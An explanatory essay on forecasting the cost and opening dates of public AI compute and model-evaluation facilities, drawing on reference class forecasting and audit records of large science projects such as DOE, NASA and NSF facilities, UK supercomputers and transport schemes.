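# Forecasting the delivery of public AI compute and model-evaluation capacity from the record of large science facilities

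## What is being forecast, and why science facilities are the comparison

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (March 2023) said the country should have a full exascale computer, capable of at least a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second, by 2026. The next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, is now due to start up in December 2027 and open to researchers in early 2028. According to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), it will reach exascale speed only in the best case.

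Several governments are building their own computing facilities and testing bodies so that they can study and check advanced AI without depending wholly on the companies that make it. Each project has a budget and a planned opening date. Forecasting its delivery means estimating how far the actual cost and opening date will differ from those planned. Governments have paid for large research facilities such as particle accelerators, telescopes and research ships for decades, and auditors have recorded how those projects went. Whether that record applies to AI facilities is open to dispute.

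### Public AI compute and evaluation capacity

"Compute" is the industry term for processors, memory, storage and networks assembled at a scale beyond everyday computers. Public AI compute is AI computing capacity that a state pays for and makes available to researchers or government bodies. Britain's main example is the AI Research Resource, which began with a £250 million investment and two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. The UK government has since funded a third machine, Zenith, at Cambridge, and plans to add a cloud service.

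The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised over £1 billion more for the resource. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) projects that the resource's capacity will grow from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. This unit measures low-precision arithmetic, which is sufficient for AI models. It is not directly comparable with "exascale", which conventionally refers to the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation.

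Much AI safety research needs this kind of hardware. Tracing the internal calculations behind a model's answer requires a copy of the model and the chips to run it. Testing whether a training method makes models deceptive requires training several versions, with and without the method. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, own such hardware and decide which questions to use it to study. Public compute lets people with no stake in the labs' products choose their own questions and repeat the labs' experiments. But safety research has no priority on most public compute, so it competes for time with medicine, climate science and other fields.

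Evaluation capacity is the staff, model access, computers and secure premises needed to test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. A shortage of any one of these can stop the work, since even excellent staff can't test a model they can't access. If testers find before release that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, for example, the developer has time to add safeguards or hold the model back. Testing after release catches what earlier tests missed, and what changes once users connect the model to new tools. Public computing and evaluation capacity overlap, because DSIT's roadmap guarantees dedicated computing time to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. A delay to a public computer can therefore reduce testing as well as research.

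### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters can estimate how long a project will take in two ways. With the inside view, they list the steps in the project's own plan, estimate how long each will take, and add up the estimates. With the outside view, they set the plan aside at first and look at how long similar projects took. These past projects are the reference class, and the base rate of an outcome is how often it occurred among them.

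Suppose a team plans a computing facility with 6 months for choosing a supplier, 18 for building work and 6 for installation and testing. The inside view, which relies only on the team's own plan, gives 30 months. Suppose also that ten comparable facilities took 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.9 times their planned duration (these figures are invented). Two of the ten finished on time, a base rate of 20%. The median is 1.35, which gives a forecast of about 40 months. The mean is 1.5, or 45 months, and is higher because one project was very late.

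Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who collects data on projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more, reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine in ten such projects exceed their budgets. His preliminary results on dams show an average delay of 45%, so a dam planned to take ten years from the decision to build until it was working took 14.5 years on average.

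Plans are consistently too optimistic, partly because they include only the steps planners foresaw, and unforeseen steps make projects late. Flyvbjerg adds "uniqueness bias", planners' tendency to see their project as one of a kind, which gives them little reason to look at other projects.

The upgrade of a British research aircraft shows the habit. In 2021 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, approved work to extend the aircraft's life to 2040. The business case rated the project "very low risk" before anyone had carried out detailed feasibility studies. The National Audit Office faulted it for ignoring other government upgrades of ageing aircraft, which had run into serious trouble that surfaced only after such studies. That reference class would have made the rating hard to justify. The new fuel system proved much harder to design than expected,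 and the schedule grew by a year. In February 2026 UKRI decided to retire the aircraft, with £46 million of the £49 million budget already spent.

The outside view can also mislead if the reference class is poorly chosen. Dam projects are a poor guide to computer projects if computer projects go wrong for different reasons, or less often.

### The life of a large science project

Science facilities pass through roughly the same stages whatever they contain. The names vary between countries, and stages often overlap.

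1. Proposal. Researchers argue for a facility and compete with other fields for a place in the queue. At UKRI, the research councils that fund each discipline rank their own ideas, an advisory committee assesses the bids, and the executive committee chooses.
2. Business case. The sponsor sets out why the project deserves the money, what it will cost and what could go wrong. Depending on the sum, UKRI, its parent department and the Treasury may all have to agree.
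3. Baseline. Approval fixes an official cost, schedule and scope. An overrun is the actual cost or duration minus this baseline, as a percentage of the baseline.
4. Construction. This covers detailed design, purchasing and building. In Edinburgh it consists of two parallel projects, a building and a computer. The supercomputing centre there, EPCC (2026), dates the start of the computer's procurement to the end of July 2026 and expects a winner in early 2027. The building's steel frame was already complete by September, as EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) records.
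5. Commissioning. Engineers install the equipment, switch it on and test it until it performs as it should. ARCHER2, Britain's previous national supercomputer, opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than anyone had planned.
6. Operation. Users get access. For a supercomputer this stage lasts about five years.

Overruns are measured from the approved baseline, so they exclude any time lost before it. The Edinburgh machine could open on its approved schedule and still arrive more than a year after the date the 2023 review recommended for an exascale computer, because the government cancelled an earlier plan in 2024 and then started again.

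Cost figures can mislead in a similar way. UKRI approved £318 million in 2022 to upgrade the John Innes Centre, a plant-science institute, and now expects to pay £368 million. The 16% increase understates the overrun because the project also made a scope cut to contain rising costs, removing part of the work described in the business case.

### Why the comparison might hold

A public AI facility has much the same funders as a telescope, and those funders cause much of the delay in science projects. UKRI's fund for large infrastructure relies on proposals from research councils, which want their own projects to win. The National Audit Office found that UKRI at first had no safeguards to challenge the resulting optimism, and that it had fixed some budgets before designs were mature. The councils' incentive is the same when the project is an AI facility.

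Annual budgets can also delay both science facilities and public compute. Between November 2023 and July 2025 UKRI, short of money overall, stopped projects from bringing spending forward from later years. Some projects were running slowly and could not use their allocations, and others that might have gone faster could not use the unspent money. The fund underspent by £81 million, or 18%, over two years. A supercomputer that depends on the same kind of allocation can be delayed in the same way, even without a technical fault.

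Project teams also start with little practice, because research bodies seldom build the same thing twice and years pass between major upgrades. Computing is only a partial exception. ARCHER2's successor will open more than six years after ARCHER2 did and will cost about ten times as much to build and run. EPCC has hosted national machines for decades, but this is the first time it has taken part in buying one.

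Much of a computing facility is also conventional building infrastructure. In Edinburgh, cooling and electrical distribution take up around 70% of the extended building, which will supply 24 megawatts to the supercomputer. A new grid connection can take several years in Britain, and the Edinburgh machine can start in 2027 only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt connection at the site. Without it, how quickly a manufacturer could ship processors would have made little difference to the start date.

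### Why it might not

One objection to this comparison is that nobody has to invent a supercomputer any more. A particle accelerator may need magnets that no factory has ever made, whereas a government that wants AI computing can order it from a manufacturer. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, did this when it chose the French manufacturer Bull to lead the €387m contract for a machine called LUMI-AI (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Buying what others have already tested should remove a good part of the technical risk, and the National Audit Office credits the biomedical database UK Biobank with managing risks by using off-the-shelf technology where it could. EPCC also notes that researchers have had time to adapt many common programs to the kind of machine it expects to buy, so Britain's slowness may help a little.

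How ready-made the purchase is depends on what the buyer asks for. Emran Mian, the senior official at DSIT, told MPs in June 2026 that his department would once have bought whatever chips seemed fastest (Public Accounts Committee, *Investment in research infrastructure*, 2026). For the next part of the AI Research Resource, it wants a system that accepts several kinds of chip, including designs from young British companies. Mian presented this as industrial policy, and it may be good policy, but it also makes the system more novel than an off-the-shelf one. That novelty could lengthen commissioning, which took a long time for ARCHER2.

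Direct evidence shows that public AI machines can be delivered quickly. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy London Economics evaluated the first stage of the AI Research Resource and called the speed of its set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years that government infrastructure usually takes. The evaluation was commissioned by the department responsible for the programme and covers only two machines. Still, two fast deliveries are hard to reconcile with a reference class in which nearly everything is late, and any forecast based on accelerators and telescopes has to account for them.

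Supercomputers need replacing after about five years, so a state that keeps up with the technology buys them often, and frequent purchases ought to build the experience that telescope projects lack. But a short working life also makes delay more serious, because eighteen months is 30% of a five-year life and 5% of a thirty-year one.

Other possible reference classes have their own problems. Flyvbjerg found that one in six large information-technology projects overran its budget by 200% on average, but his best-known example, the patient-record and computing programme of Britain's National Health Service, was largely a matter of software and organisation. In December 2025, 14 of 24 current UKRI projects reported that they expected to achieve their agreed outcomes and faced no major threat to delivery, but these were the projects' own assessments. No project in the fund had yet finished, so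 they cannot supply a base rate for completed work.

Evaluation capacity fits the comparison least well because so much of it consists of staff. The nearest parallel among Britain's recent science projects may be the National Quantum Computing Centre, which moved fast on buildings and equipment but struggled to recruit and keep staff. Private companies wanted the same specialists, and the centre's parent council froze hiring for a year. Construction statistics for telescopes are of little use in forecasting staffing problems like these.

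### The three quantities to estimate

The first is cost, and a forecaster has to state what the figure includes. The £750 million for the Edinburgh machine covers building it, running it for five years and a reserve for unexpected costs. A contract price alone may cover much less, so comparing the two could show an overrun or a saving where none exists.

The date of first use here means the first day that outside researchers or government testers can run their own work. Ministers tend to celebrate earlier milestones, such as completing a steel frame or switching on the machine. In Edinburgh, first use should come weeks or a few months after the machine is switched on, if commissioning goes better than it did for ARCHER2.

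The last quantity is how far the public facility falls short of what frontier labs have on that date. This gap depends on the delay and on how fast everyone else is advancing. ARCHER2 was the 22nd fastest computer in the world when it opened in November 2021, and would have been 13th had it opened in May 2020 as planned. Machines that open on time also fall behind. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the same ranking between November 2025 and November 2026, as Salmon notes. The ranking relies on owners volunteering their results, which private companies need not do, so a machine's rank may considerably overstate its standing against the labs.

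## How past overruns become a forecast

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's cost or duration from the spread of outcomes in its reference class. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) divides the method into three steps and applies them to dams with walls over 15 metres high.

1. Choose the class. It has to be broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough that its members resemble the planned project. Of about 45,000 such dams in the world, Ansar and colleagues took all those with reliable cost and schedule data, which left 245.
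2. Establish the distribution. Calculate each past project's overrun and sort the results from lowest to highest, which shows how often overruns of each size occurred.
3. Place the new project in the distribution. The simplest choice is to treat it as an ordinary member of the class, with the same chance of each overrun as its predecessors had.

A longer version of the third step leaves some room for the team's own judgement. As Brown, Lux and Cowan describe in *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates*, the forecaster guesses where the project will fall, estimates how well such guesses have matched outcomes (a correlation r between 0 and 1), and pulls the guess towards the class average:

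corrected overrun = average + r × (guess − average)

Suppose past projects overran by 40% on average, the team expects an overrun of 10%, and r, the weight given to the team's estimate, is 0.3 (all invented figures). The corrected overrun is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40), or 31%. If such estimates have no record of being right, r is zero and the forecast is the 40% average for past projects.

In the data behind the distribution, Ansar and colleagues measured each dam's schedule from approval by financiers and decision-makers to full commercial operation. Their cost overruns exclude inflation and interest on debt, so they can't predict the final bill in nominal terms.

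### From psychology to transport budgets

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 blamed over-optimistic estimates on the inside view. Their evidence, as Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting*, was a limited set of laboratory experiments. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors brought data from real projects, starting with 258 transport schemes in 2002. They added a second explanation, "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. Forecasters can use past outcomes to correct an estimate without knowing whether its promoters believed it.

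In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned the method into guidance for Britain's Department for Transport. The first project to use it was a tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters expected to cost £320 million, including £64 million of contingency (a reserve for unexpected costs). Brown and colleagues report that the engineering firm Arup removed the contingency and applied the guidance to the remaining £256 million. Arup estimated a 50% chance that the tram would cost no more than £357 million (the P50) and an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million (the P80). It warned that both figures were probably too low, because the guidance assumed a project at the point of final approval and the tram was at an earlier stage.

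The tram opened in May 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices, 57% above the P80. One such result can't discredit the method, because one project in five should exceed its P80, but it shows that a P80 doesn't limit how far those projects can exceed it.

Britain was the first European country to require the method for new government transport projects, and Denmark soon followed. Other countries, including Norway, Australia and the Netherlands, have used it on individual government projects. Britain's requirement now covers every project in the Government Major Projects Portfolio, the list of the state's largest and riskiest.

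### Working the formula

The calculation takes one line:

forecast = estimate × (1 + uplift)

The uplift is the percentage added to an estimate to reduce the risk of overrun to a chosen level. A funder who will accept a 20% risk uses the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within, and the estimate with this uplift added is the P80. A funder who will accept a 50% risk uses the median overrun, which gives the P50.

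The Department for Transport's current figures come from *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020). Oxford Global Projects is a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's. The overruns below are measured from the full business case, when the sponsor decides to build.

| Past projects | Number with cost data | Median cost overrun | 80th percentile, cost | Number with schedule data | Median schedule overrun | 80th percentile, schedule |
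|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 50% | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |
| IT, UK only | 171 | 0% | 30% | 36 | 51% | 140% |

A railway estimated at £500 million and planned to take five years has a P50 cost of £595 million (£500 million × 1.19) and a P80 cost of £800 million (£500 million × 1.60). The same arithmetic gives a duration of six years at P50 and just over eight at P80.

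The estimate used in the formula must exclude contingency because the past estimates in the data exclude it. Applying the uplift to an estimate that already includes contingency counts the same risk twice.

The label "P80" can also mislead. Project teams often produce a P80 by modelling the risks in their own plan, so it leaves out any risks they failed to foresee. Oxford Global Projects reserves "P80" for such models and writes "RCF80" for the 80th percentile of past projects. Crossrail, the east-west railway under London, rejected the official uplifts in favour of its own risk model and reported costs at P50 and P95. Its expected cost rose from £14.8 billion in 2010 to £18.9 billion in 2021. Brown and colleagues suggest that rejecting a forecast based on past projects may have contributed to the increase, though a single railway is weak evidence for that.

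The uplift also depends on when the estimate is made. Oxford Global Projects compared estimates made at successive stages of approval for 2,522 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. Later estimates had fewer extreme overruns, but typical overruns changed much less. A funder budgeting at P80 therefore gains more from waiting for a mature design than one budgeting at P50.

The median project among the 36 British IT projects met its budget but took 50% longer than planned. The sample is small, but *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found a milder version of the same pattern in public-sector IT, where the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected. Judged on cost alone, these projects would have looked well run.

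### Fat tails

The median overrun for buildings is 13%, but the mean is 44%. A minority of very expensive projects pulls the mean up. When extreme outcomes are much more common than a normal bell curve would allow, statisticians say the distribution has a fat tail, and the Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe one. Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, and let x_min be the point where the tail begins. For any x above that point,

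P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) controls how quickly extreme results become rare. If α is 3, an eighth of the projects that reach any given value in the tail also reach twice that value, and one in a thousand reach ten times it. If α is 1, half reach twice the value and a tenth reach ten times it.

For α above 1, the mean of the tail is α × x_min / (α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls towards 1. At α = 1 the mean is infinite. If we divide the tail into bands, each running from some cost to twice that cost, every band contains half as many projects as the one before, but they cost twice as much, so each band adds the same amount to the mean. There are infinitely many bands, so the total is infinite. Below 1, each band adds more than the last, so the mean is infinite there too.

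Real overruns are always finite, if only because governments cancel projects. But the average overrun in a forecaster's data doesn't settle, because each new disaster can shift it. Percentiles don't have this problem, and a P80 exists whatever the value of α.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*. They fitted theoretical distributions to the data, tested the medians and the tails, and estimated the tail exponent α for each type. Only IT had an α of 1 or less. Percival's summary of the study for public-sector managers, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives the sample as 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT, and the IT exponent as 0.92. At that exponent, 53% of projects that reach a given value in the tail go on to reach twice that value, and 12% reach ten times it.

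Simpler measures understate the risk of IT projects. About 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, and the average overrun among those was 453%. A department that applies the 50% uplift from the table to a £100 million IT project would set aside £150 million. It would have roughly a one-in-five chance of needing more, and the average final cost in those cases would be about £550 million.

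This also weakens a common defence of budgeting at the P50, which is that a funder with many projects can pay for overruns on some with savings on others. When α is 1 or less, the overrun on a single project can use up the savings from all the others.

Analysts can unintentionally hide the risk of extreme overruns by removing outliers. Oxford Global Projects dropped the top and bottom 5% of projects before calculating the means in its transport report, and got a mean overrun of 42% for IT. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a mean of 73% from a different IT sample of similar size. The samples may differ in other ways, but trimming removes the extreme overruns that make IT projects risky. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) lists removing outliers among bad practices.

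It is doubtful whether a public AI computer belongs with these IT projects. The transport report describes its IT category as "IT system development", which is closer to writing a benefits system than to buying processors. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, blame IT overruns on dependencies between components, and showed in a computer simulation that a fault in one component can set off a chain of faults in others. The 2025 study suggests two more causes, custom-built design and hasty decisions, and recommends modular construction and slower decision-making. Supercomputers consist largely of thousands of identical units. If these explanations are right, supercomputer hardware should have a thinner tail of overruns than custom software, though the software that runs it may not.

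Flyvbjerg's best-known list, the table of 25 project types in his 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done* (reprinted by energyskeptic in *Why large projects fail*), has no separate category for research facilities or data centres. The closest categories are buildings, IT and aerospace, so a forecaster who wants a reference class for a public AI facility has to assemble one.

### When no past project matches

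Fusion power planners face the same difficulty more acutely, because nobody has completed a fusion power plant. Britain's STEP programme, which aims to build a prototype, commissioned a reference class of more than 250 projects worth over $600 billion. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes such classes as mixtures of nuclear fission plants, space missions, major transport schemes and large scientific facilities. The last group includes ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

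These projects serve very different purposes. Planners chose them for their similar scale, complexity and novelty, assuming that those qualities cause overruns whatever the project is for. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that risks may not transfer between such different fields, but they see no other practical way to base a correction on evidence.

STEP obtained P50 overruns for cost and time from its class, but the figures are confidential. As a check, Brown and colleagues made a small comparison from public data and found an average uplift of 118%. They warn that their sample falls short of the 20 to 30 projects that guidance recommends. They also misstate two overruns by giving the final cost as a percentage of the estimate. They report Crossrail's rise from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion as an increase of 128%, when it is 28%, and a rise from £48 billion to £125 billion on High Speed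 2 (HS2), another British railway, as an overrun of 260%, when it is 160%. If the 118% contains the same error, the average overrun in their sample was 18%, which would not support their suggestion that fusion plants might need an uplift above 100%.

When Sweden needed a forecast for dismantling nuclear power stations, it had no class of completed projects to draw on, so it used overruns from transport projects as a floor (Flyvbjerg 2025, *The Uniqueness Trap*). The floor is not a best estimate, but the true overrun is unlikely to fall below it, provided that dismantling a reactor is at least as hard to predict as building a road.

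A common objection to using a class like this is that the project is too unusual for any comparison. In Flyvbjerg's survey, 28% of 219 project managers gave a score of seven or more out of ten to the statement that their project was unique and so difficult to compare with others. Some of them may have been right, but novelty adds ways for a plan to go wrong, so it is a poor reason for relying on the plan instead.

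### Does the method forecast better?

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of reference class forecasting published between 2001 and 2025. The method does better in most of the direct comparisons. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that, for 420 completed buildings in Turkey, cost forecasts with uplifts were closer to actual costs than the original contract sums were. Chadee and colleagues reached a similar result for public housing when they tested forecasts against past projects. For transport projects in Britain and the United States, Park found the method more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations of a project's risks.

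Two of the results suggest limits to the method. In the Turkish data, reference classes gave the best forecasts early on, but statistical models fitted to the projects did better once designs were complete. An uplift also helps little where estimates have no consistent bias to correct. In Iceland, Fridgeirsson found no clear reason to adopt the method for transport, probably because estimates there were already fairly accurate.

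Other evidence is weaker than it appears. A much-cited test by Batselier and Vanhoucke used a single construction project. Oxford Global Projects also cites studies of nine and ten British offshore wind farms, in which the method raised the probability of finishing on time and on budget. A larger budget is easier to keep to, so that result is little evidence of accuracy. The consultancy also sells reference class forecasts, another reason to give the university studies more weight.

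These tests support the method where there are many similar past projects and where estimates have usually been too low. None of them involved research facilities or supercomputers. Oxford Global Projects concludes that the best forecasts combine the outside view with a detailed estimate based on the plan. This fits the Turkish result that the plan deserves more weight as the design matures.

### Disputes over the method

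Any project belongs to many reference classes, and the choice of class can change the forecast more than any later calculation. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecasting*, a presentation on 202 nuclear plants, gives a mean cost overrun of 95% for pressurised water reactors and 179% for boiling water reactors, though the difference is not statistically significant. The presentation also suggests that a broad class might leave out American plants when forecasting cost and Japanese plants when forecasting schedules. Each exclusion has a reason, but a forecaster who is free to make several can get close to whatever number the sponsor wants.

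The usual solution is to pool the data first and split them only where a test finds a real difference. This helps if there are enough projects, but only seven of the nuclear plants with cost data were the first of their kind, which is too few for a reliable forecast. Publishing the results for several plausible reference classes is more honest, though less convenient. For example, a 30-month plan becomes about 50 months at P80 with the buildings data in the table above, and 72 months with the British IT data.

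Small reference classes can also miss the worst outcomes. A random sample of 20 projects has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing none of the worst 5% of outcomes, which matter most if the tail is fat. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful results, and that may be true for estimating a median.

The dispute over causes has been much angrier. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues call behavioural bias the root cause of overruns, and reject explanations based on changes of scope or on complexity. They were answering Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had called their findings "fake news" and argued for measuring overruns from the contract rather than the decision to build. Overruns measured from the contract are smaller on average, because the contract comes later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract sum is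 the right baseline for judging a contractor, and the approved budget is the right one for judging whether decision-makers knew what they were agreeing to. The approved budget is clearly more useful to a government deciding whether to fund an AI facility.

Love and other critics also argue that estimators make honest errors in both directions, and that large projects are hard to predict. A later paper by Ika, Love and Pinto accepts that bias and error both contribute. Forecasters can use the formula without settling this dispute, because past overruns include the effects of every cause, known or unknown. But the cause matters when conditions change. If optimism drove past overruns and a sponsor has since learned to estimate honestly, the old uplift will be too high. If past overruns happened because sponsors enlarged their projects halfway through, a project with a fixed design should need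 a smaller uplift. A forecaster can't tell from a distribution of overruns which of these applies, which is why Pinto objects to correcting the effects while neglecting the causes.

Outsiders also can't check much of the data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that data should ideally be public, but say that the organisations supplying them often insist on non-disclosure agreements. They argue that their figures are biased low, because managers with embarrassing records have the most reason to withhold data. That is plausible, but other people still can't test the choice of projects or repeat the analysis. STEP, a public programme, keeps even its headline percentages confidential. Published percentiles like those for British transport partly solve the problem, because other forecasters can at least use them and compare them with later results.

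Finally, an uplift can become a spending target. A contractor who knows that a £500 million railway has an £800 million budget has less reason to bid low, and managers have less reason to refuse additions. The forecast may then come true because the money was available. HS2 tried to limit this in its first phase by adding to its £34.7 billion estimate in two steps, with a target cost of £40 billion at P50 and a funding limit of £45 billion at P75, both from a class of 526 projects. Keeping the reserve out of the working budget gives managers a lower target, but it can't hold costs down by itself, and HS2's later estimates exceeded both figures.

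## What the records of large science facilities show

Auditors and funders in the United States and Britain publish records that a forecaster can use to start building a reference class for research facilities. Each funder defines success differently, so a project that fails one funder's test might pass another's, and the scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know how they were assigned.

### Most budgets hold, but a few fail badly

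The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs national laboratories, cleans up nuclear sites and stores emergency oil. DOE's *Overall Root Cause Analysis (RCA) / Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Performance Metrics* (2026) covers 24 construction projects that ended, or that DOE expects to end, in the three fiscal years to September 2026. Their approved budgets ranged from $37 million to just over $1 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for the US Congress, explains that DOE approves the baseline at one formal decision point and the start of construction at the next.

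DOE counts a project as a success if it delivers its original scope for no more than 110% of the approved cost. By DOE's count, 17 of the 24 projects (71%) succeeded, short of a 90% target. Four failed on cost, with overruns of 27%, 29%, 58% and 68%. Three failed on scope. DOE cancelled one of these and expects the other two, both at its oil reserves, to finish without all the work in their baselines. Together, the 24 projects cost $5.2 billion, 8% more than their baselines of $4.8 billion.

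DOE uses different schedule tests for short and long projects, both measured from the date it approves construction. A project planned to take less than five years passes if it finishes no more than 12 months late, and a longer one passes if it overruns its planned duration by no more than 20%. The test for short projects is proportionally looser, since a two-year project can take three years, a 50% overrun, and still pass. All 11 short projects passed, as did 6 of the 12 longer ones. The looser test makes the short projects' perfect record less impressive, but it is still useful for a government planning a two-year computing project to know that none of the 11 finished more than a year late.

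Only two of the 24 projects are scientific instruments, and both produce X-rays. The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade, near Chicago, cost exactly its $815 million baseline and passed its schedule test. LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California, cost 8% more than its baseline of just over $1 billion and failed its schedule test. The rest include laboratory buildings, power lines, landfill cells and waste stores. Some of these may be a better guide to an AI facility than an X-ray laser is, because much of an AI facility is electrical and cooling equipment. Argonne National Laboratory expanded its electrical supply for the baseline cost of $61 million, and the Nevada nuclear test site replaced a high-voltage line for 6% less than planned. Both projects passed their schedule tests.

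The department's Office of Science did better than the rest of DOE. All six of its projects met the cost and scope target, and five met the schedule target. This pattern goes back to at least 2008, when GAO's *Office of Science Has Kept Majority of Projects within Budget* examined 42 of the office's projects and recommended that DOE consider extending the office's system of independent reviews to other parts of the department. Good reviews may explain some of the difference, but the office also has fewer projects that involve nuclear materials.

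One of the 17 successes doesn't appear to meet DOE's own test. DOE approved a new utility shaft for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico, at $197 million. It cost $282 million, or 143% of the baseline. The shaft also failed its schedule test, yet DOE marks it as a success on cost and scope and gives no reason.

General leniency can't explain this, because DOE gave failing marks to a ventilation system at the same site that rose from $288 million to $485 million, and to a uranium project in Tennessee that overran by only 27%. The department may have approved extra work or a larger budget for the shaft and judged it against that, while leaving the original figure in the list. Or it may have made a clerical error. Under the rule as written, the score is 16 of 24, or 67%. The change is small, but a forecaster would do better to ignore the marks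 and use the dollar figures, which DOE gives for every project and which are enough to calculate percentiles.

NASA's projects are larger and more novel. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 major projects, each costing over $250 million, that had completed development or reached its final phase since 2009. Twenty-three of them exceeded their baseline development cost by 15% or more, the point at which NASA must notify Congress. Three projects linked to Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, overran by nearly $7 billion between them, almost half the total overrun for all 53.

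A little more than half of NASA projects have avoided a large overrun, while the average overrun depends heavily on the Artemis projects. GAO notes that these projects rely on one another, so trouble in one can delay them all. A national supercomputer depends on fewer other projects, although the Edinburgh machine can't start without its building.

The next annual audit, GAO's *NASA* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers 18 projects in development. Only two projects slipped, by a month each, and three reported cost increases totalling $501 million. The Interstellar Mapping and Acceleration Probe launched three months early with $22 million of its development budget unspent. The cumulative overrun for the 18 projects rose from $4.4 billion to nearly $4.7 billion, and the cumulative delay rose from 13.1 to 14 years.

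Again, a few projects account for most of the cost overrun and delay. The Orion crew capsule has cost about $3.5 billion more to develop than its $6.8 billion baseline, which is almost three-quarters of the total overrun. An experimental supersonic aircraft, a radar satellite built with India, and Orion together account for about nine and a half of the 14 years of delay.

### Staying within budget by building less

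All the major projects of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) are within their authorised cost, largely because NSF's rules make a cost overrun the last resort. Under the "No Cost Overrun" policy, in force since February 2008, the budget at a project's preliminary design review must include enough contingency to cover every foreseeable risk. After the final design review, NSF sets a ceiling on the total cost. If costs then rise, NSF expects the team to draw on the contingency, rearrange the remaining work or cut the project's scope. NSF will seek a higher ceiling only if these measures aren't enough.

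GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026) reports that, as of July 2025, NSF had seven major projects under construction, with cost ceilings totalling about $2.2 billion. None had exceeded its ceiling, but the schedules of four had slipped by 4 to 27 months since GAO's previous report in June 2024.

Four delays in seven projects understates the problem, because two of the seven, a programme of Antarctic works and the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, had no earlier date for GAO to compare. Of the other five, only a detector upgrade at the Large Hadron Collider avoided a delay, and its completion date became a month earlier. The longest delay was to a project to build three research ships, whose completion date moved back by more than two years between two reports published less than two years apart. The shipyard was short of workers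 and space, and the ships' electrical systems were complex. To protect its remaining contingency, the project saved $2.5 million by buying fewer spare propulsion drives than planned.

NSF cut much more from its project to modernise its Antarctic bases, which began with six buildings. In June 2022 it dropped four that it had not yet started building, because the pandemic and the difficulty of building in Antarctica had pushed costs too high. In May 2024 it stopped work on a fifth, a vehicle centre, which left only a lodging building. The contractor had put the vehicle centre's foundation in the wrong place, the design had faults, there were too few staff and a crane arrived late.

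The dropped buildings may still be paid for from another budget. NSF plans to build the vehicle centre and other dropped buildings under a separate Antarctic programme, and has moved $36.9 million from earlier years' funds into that programme. By July 2025 it had not yet revised the original project's authorised cost of $410 million to reflect the loss of five of the six buildings, so the project counted as within budget with the sixth still unfinished.

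A forecaster can correct for scope cuts by dividing the cost by the share of the original scope that the project delivers:

adjusted overrun = (actual cost ÷ baseline cost) ÷ share of scope delivered − 1

Overruns can be adjusted for lost scope by dividing the final cost by the share of the scope delivered, so a project that spends exactly its budget and delivers 80% of its scope has an adjusted overrun of 25%. Britain's John Innes Centre upgrade now costs 16% more than UKRI approved. If the project had also lost a tenth of its scope (an invented figure), the adjusted overrun would be 29%. It is hard to decide what share of the scope each part represents, because one laboratory may matter more than three offices. The scope of a computer is easier to measure, since a buyer can count processors. But processors are also easy to cut, so a forecast of a public computer's cost and opening date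 is incomplete unless it specifies the capacity.

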